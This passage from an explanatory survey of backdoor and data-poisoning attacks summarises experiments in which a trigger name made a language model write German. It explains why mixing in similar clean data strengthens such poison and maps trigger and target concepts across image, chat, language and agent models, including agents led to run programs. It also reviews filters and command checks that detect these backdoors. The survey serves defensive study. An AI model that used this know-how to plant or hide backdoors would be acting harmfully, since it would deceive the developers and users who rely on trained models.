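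The same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the result. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned lists, the name and the task always occur together, so the model can learn to write German whenever it writes lists, which has no effect in conversation. In the clean lists, the task occurs without German, so only the name predicts German.

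They illustrate this with a simple regression model. Let *n<sub>p</sub>* and *n<sub>c</sub>* be the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and let *s* measure how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The share of the trait that the trigger brings out is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + s\,n_c)}$$

The constants *a* and *c* set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give *L* = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises *L* to 76%. If the clean data are unrelated (*s* = 0), *L* stays at 3%. Similarly, replacing the clean lists with general instructions and answers in the experiment produced no German.

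The digit classifier behaved similarly. The researchers labelled digits from 0 to 4 as "7" when the image had a white patch in one corner. With 500 such images, the patch made the classifier label 9.8% of the other digits as "7". When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, this rose to 60.5%. But even without the extra data, the patch nearly always worked on digits from 0 to 4, so a test on those digits would have revealed the poison.

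With enough poisoned lists, the smaller language model learned to answer in German without any clean lists, so clean data don't always strengthen a poison. But a data source that passes a test on its own could still create a backdoor once a developer mixes it with similar data.

### Which signals carry over

Most of the terms used for image encoders have an equivalent in the other models:

| Model | In place of clean accuracy | Trigger | In place of the target class |
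|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text model | Zero-shot accuracy, or how often a search finds the right picture | A pattern in a picture or words in a query | A class that the attacker names in captions |
| Chat model with an image encoder | Scores for describing pictures and answering questions about them | A pattern in a picture | A picture |
| Language model | Benchmark scores or perplexity | A string of text | A behaviour, such as writing gibberish |
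| Agent | Success at ordinary tasks | A string in anything the agent reads | An action, such as running a program |

Triggered embeddings also bunch together in image-text models, although BadVision shows that an attacker can defeat a search that relies on this. The search is harder for language models because DECREE makes small adjustments to a candidate trigger, which isn't possible with words, and because the tester doesn't know which behaviour to look for.

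In image-text data, a poisoned caption often doesn't fit its picture, so filters can look for mismatches as well as for the isolated groups that density-based filtering finds. Liang and colleagues designed BadCLIP++ partly to make such mismatches less obvious, by keeping the original caption and adding to it.

In text, the signal depends on the attacker's goal. Zhang and colleagues expect that perplexity filters may catch documents full of gibberish, but that most filters would miss poison written in ordinary English. An imperfect filter can still help. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, so removing 150 of the 250 would probably have stopped it, although an attacker could respond by planting more.

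A backdoored agent has to issue a malicious command before it can do harm, which gives defenders another chance to detect the backdoor. Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run and asking a person to confirm risky ones. Like a filter on incoming images, this works only after somebody triggers the backdoor. But the defender doesn't need to know the trigger, and the command looks suspicious even when the file path that triggered it does not.
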